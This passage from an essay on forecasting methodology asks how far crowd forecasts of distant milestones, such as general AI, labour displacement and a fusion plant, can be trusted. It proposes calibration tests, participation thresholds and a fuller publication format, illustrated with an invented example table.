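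But the other 240 may not resemble it. Any milestone that can be scored within a few years is one that forecasters thought was near, and they could usually list its remaining steps. 80,000 Hours points out that superforecasters and similar groups earned their standing by forecasting near-term events, and that their skill may not extend to something distant and radically new. *The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* cites an argument by the forecasting researchers Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock that predictions of general AI are very far from meeting the conditions for a useful forecast. Metaculus concedes part of the point for its labour hub. It cites its good calibration, but adds that the hub's questions run longer than the site's average and that past performance doesn't guarantee future results.

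An analyst can test part of this by measuring coverage separately for forecasts one, two and three years ahead. If the share of outcomes between the crowd's quartiles falls from 50% to 42% to 35%, nobody should trust the same crowd's ten-year forecasts. If it stays at 50%, trusting them is more reasonable, though still a guess.

This reply is stronger against a median date than against the near end of the curve. If a crowd has passed the test at three years, its probability of an event within three years deserves some trust, but its median in the 2040s deserves much less. It therefore makes sense to use the tested threshold probability as the indicator and publish the median beside it, labelled as untested.

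### Publishing before the tests are complete

Collecting 240 scorable date questions could take a platform many years, and people have to plan for new technology in the meantime. If no careful forecast exists, they will use a company head's prediction or the odds shown on television. Metaculus defends its hub on these grounds, saying it fills a gap that would otherwise be filled mostly by speculation. Early publication also attracts forecasters and builds the archive that the later tests need.

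Sceptics answer that a date from a question with few forecasters means little, whether it moves or not. Metaculus reports a median of 27 active forecasters per question, and in a crowd that size the newest forecast holds about 11% of the weight. If the crowd's median date is ten years away under a constant hazard, one newcomer who rules the event out for 15 years pushes that date back by almost two years. A date that doesn't move isn't reassuring either, because perhaps nobody has looked at the question for months. A trader who spots a mistake in a financial price can profit from correcting it, but a forecaster who spots one on Metaculus gets only one vote among many.

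Warnings don't fully meet this objection, because they are rarely repeated with the number. The CNBC graphic had no room for quartiles. A publisher can do more by withholding the number until it has passed the tests that don't depend on outcomes. On the first day, the publisher can check the definition, the probability on past dates, the stability of the median and the coherence with related questions. A date that fails any of these tests should appear only as research, while one that passes them all can appear as an indicator in development, with a published deadline for testing coverage, excess drift and skill. The publisher should also set a minimum number of people who have forecast in the past three months, and suspend the series when participation falls below it.

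### What to publish

A single date leaves out most of what a reader needs. The table shows an invented monthly entry for the fusion plant whose median forecast date moved from 2033 to 2037 between 2027 and 2029.

| Item | Entry for January 2029 |
|---|---|
| Chance before 2031 | 14% (coverage tested at this horizon) |
| Median date | start of 2037 (untested at this horizon) |
| Quartiles | spring 2032 and start of 2045 |
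| Chance of never | 5%, from a separate question |
| Forecasters | 140, of whom 38 forecast in the past three months |
| Age of forecasts | half of the weight is less than five weeks old |
| Probability on past dates | 0.6% before correction |
| Expected drift since January 2027 | 2 years later |
| Actual drift since January 2027 | 4 years later |
| Last change of method | 12 March 2028: bots excluded from the aggregate |

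The probability that a milestone will never be reached needs its own question, with a rule for when to stop waiting, such as a closing date in 2100. The age of the forecasts should be calculated with the same weights as the median. Otherwise, 100 old forecasts that barely affect the median would make a recently updated date look outdated.

When the entry lists expected drift beside actual drift, readers can see that waiting alone accounts for half of the four-year move. The entry should also give any reasons forecasters offer for the other half, or say that the cause is unknown if they offer none.

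The statistics page for Metaculus's labour hub comes closest to this form. For every question, it lists the number of active forecasters, the quartiles and a measure of how far the average forecaster is from the combined curve. It doesn't give forecast ages or expected drift. The main page shows medians, and readers reach the statistics page through a link in the methodology notes.

The publisher must also keep every past value as first published. If old values are recalculated under a new formula, the crowd's original forecasts can no longer be compared with what happened. When the method changes, the publisher should date the change and run the old and new versions together for several months, so readers can tell a jump caused by the formula from one caused by forecasters. Changes to the questions in a composite should be handled the same way. The hub's group of "most vulnerable" occupations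 consists of the three with the worst forecasts for 2035, so its members can change whenever the forecasts do. A fall in the group's average may only mean that one occupation has replaced another.
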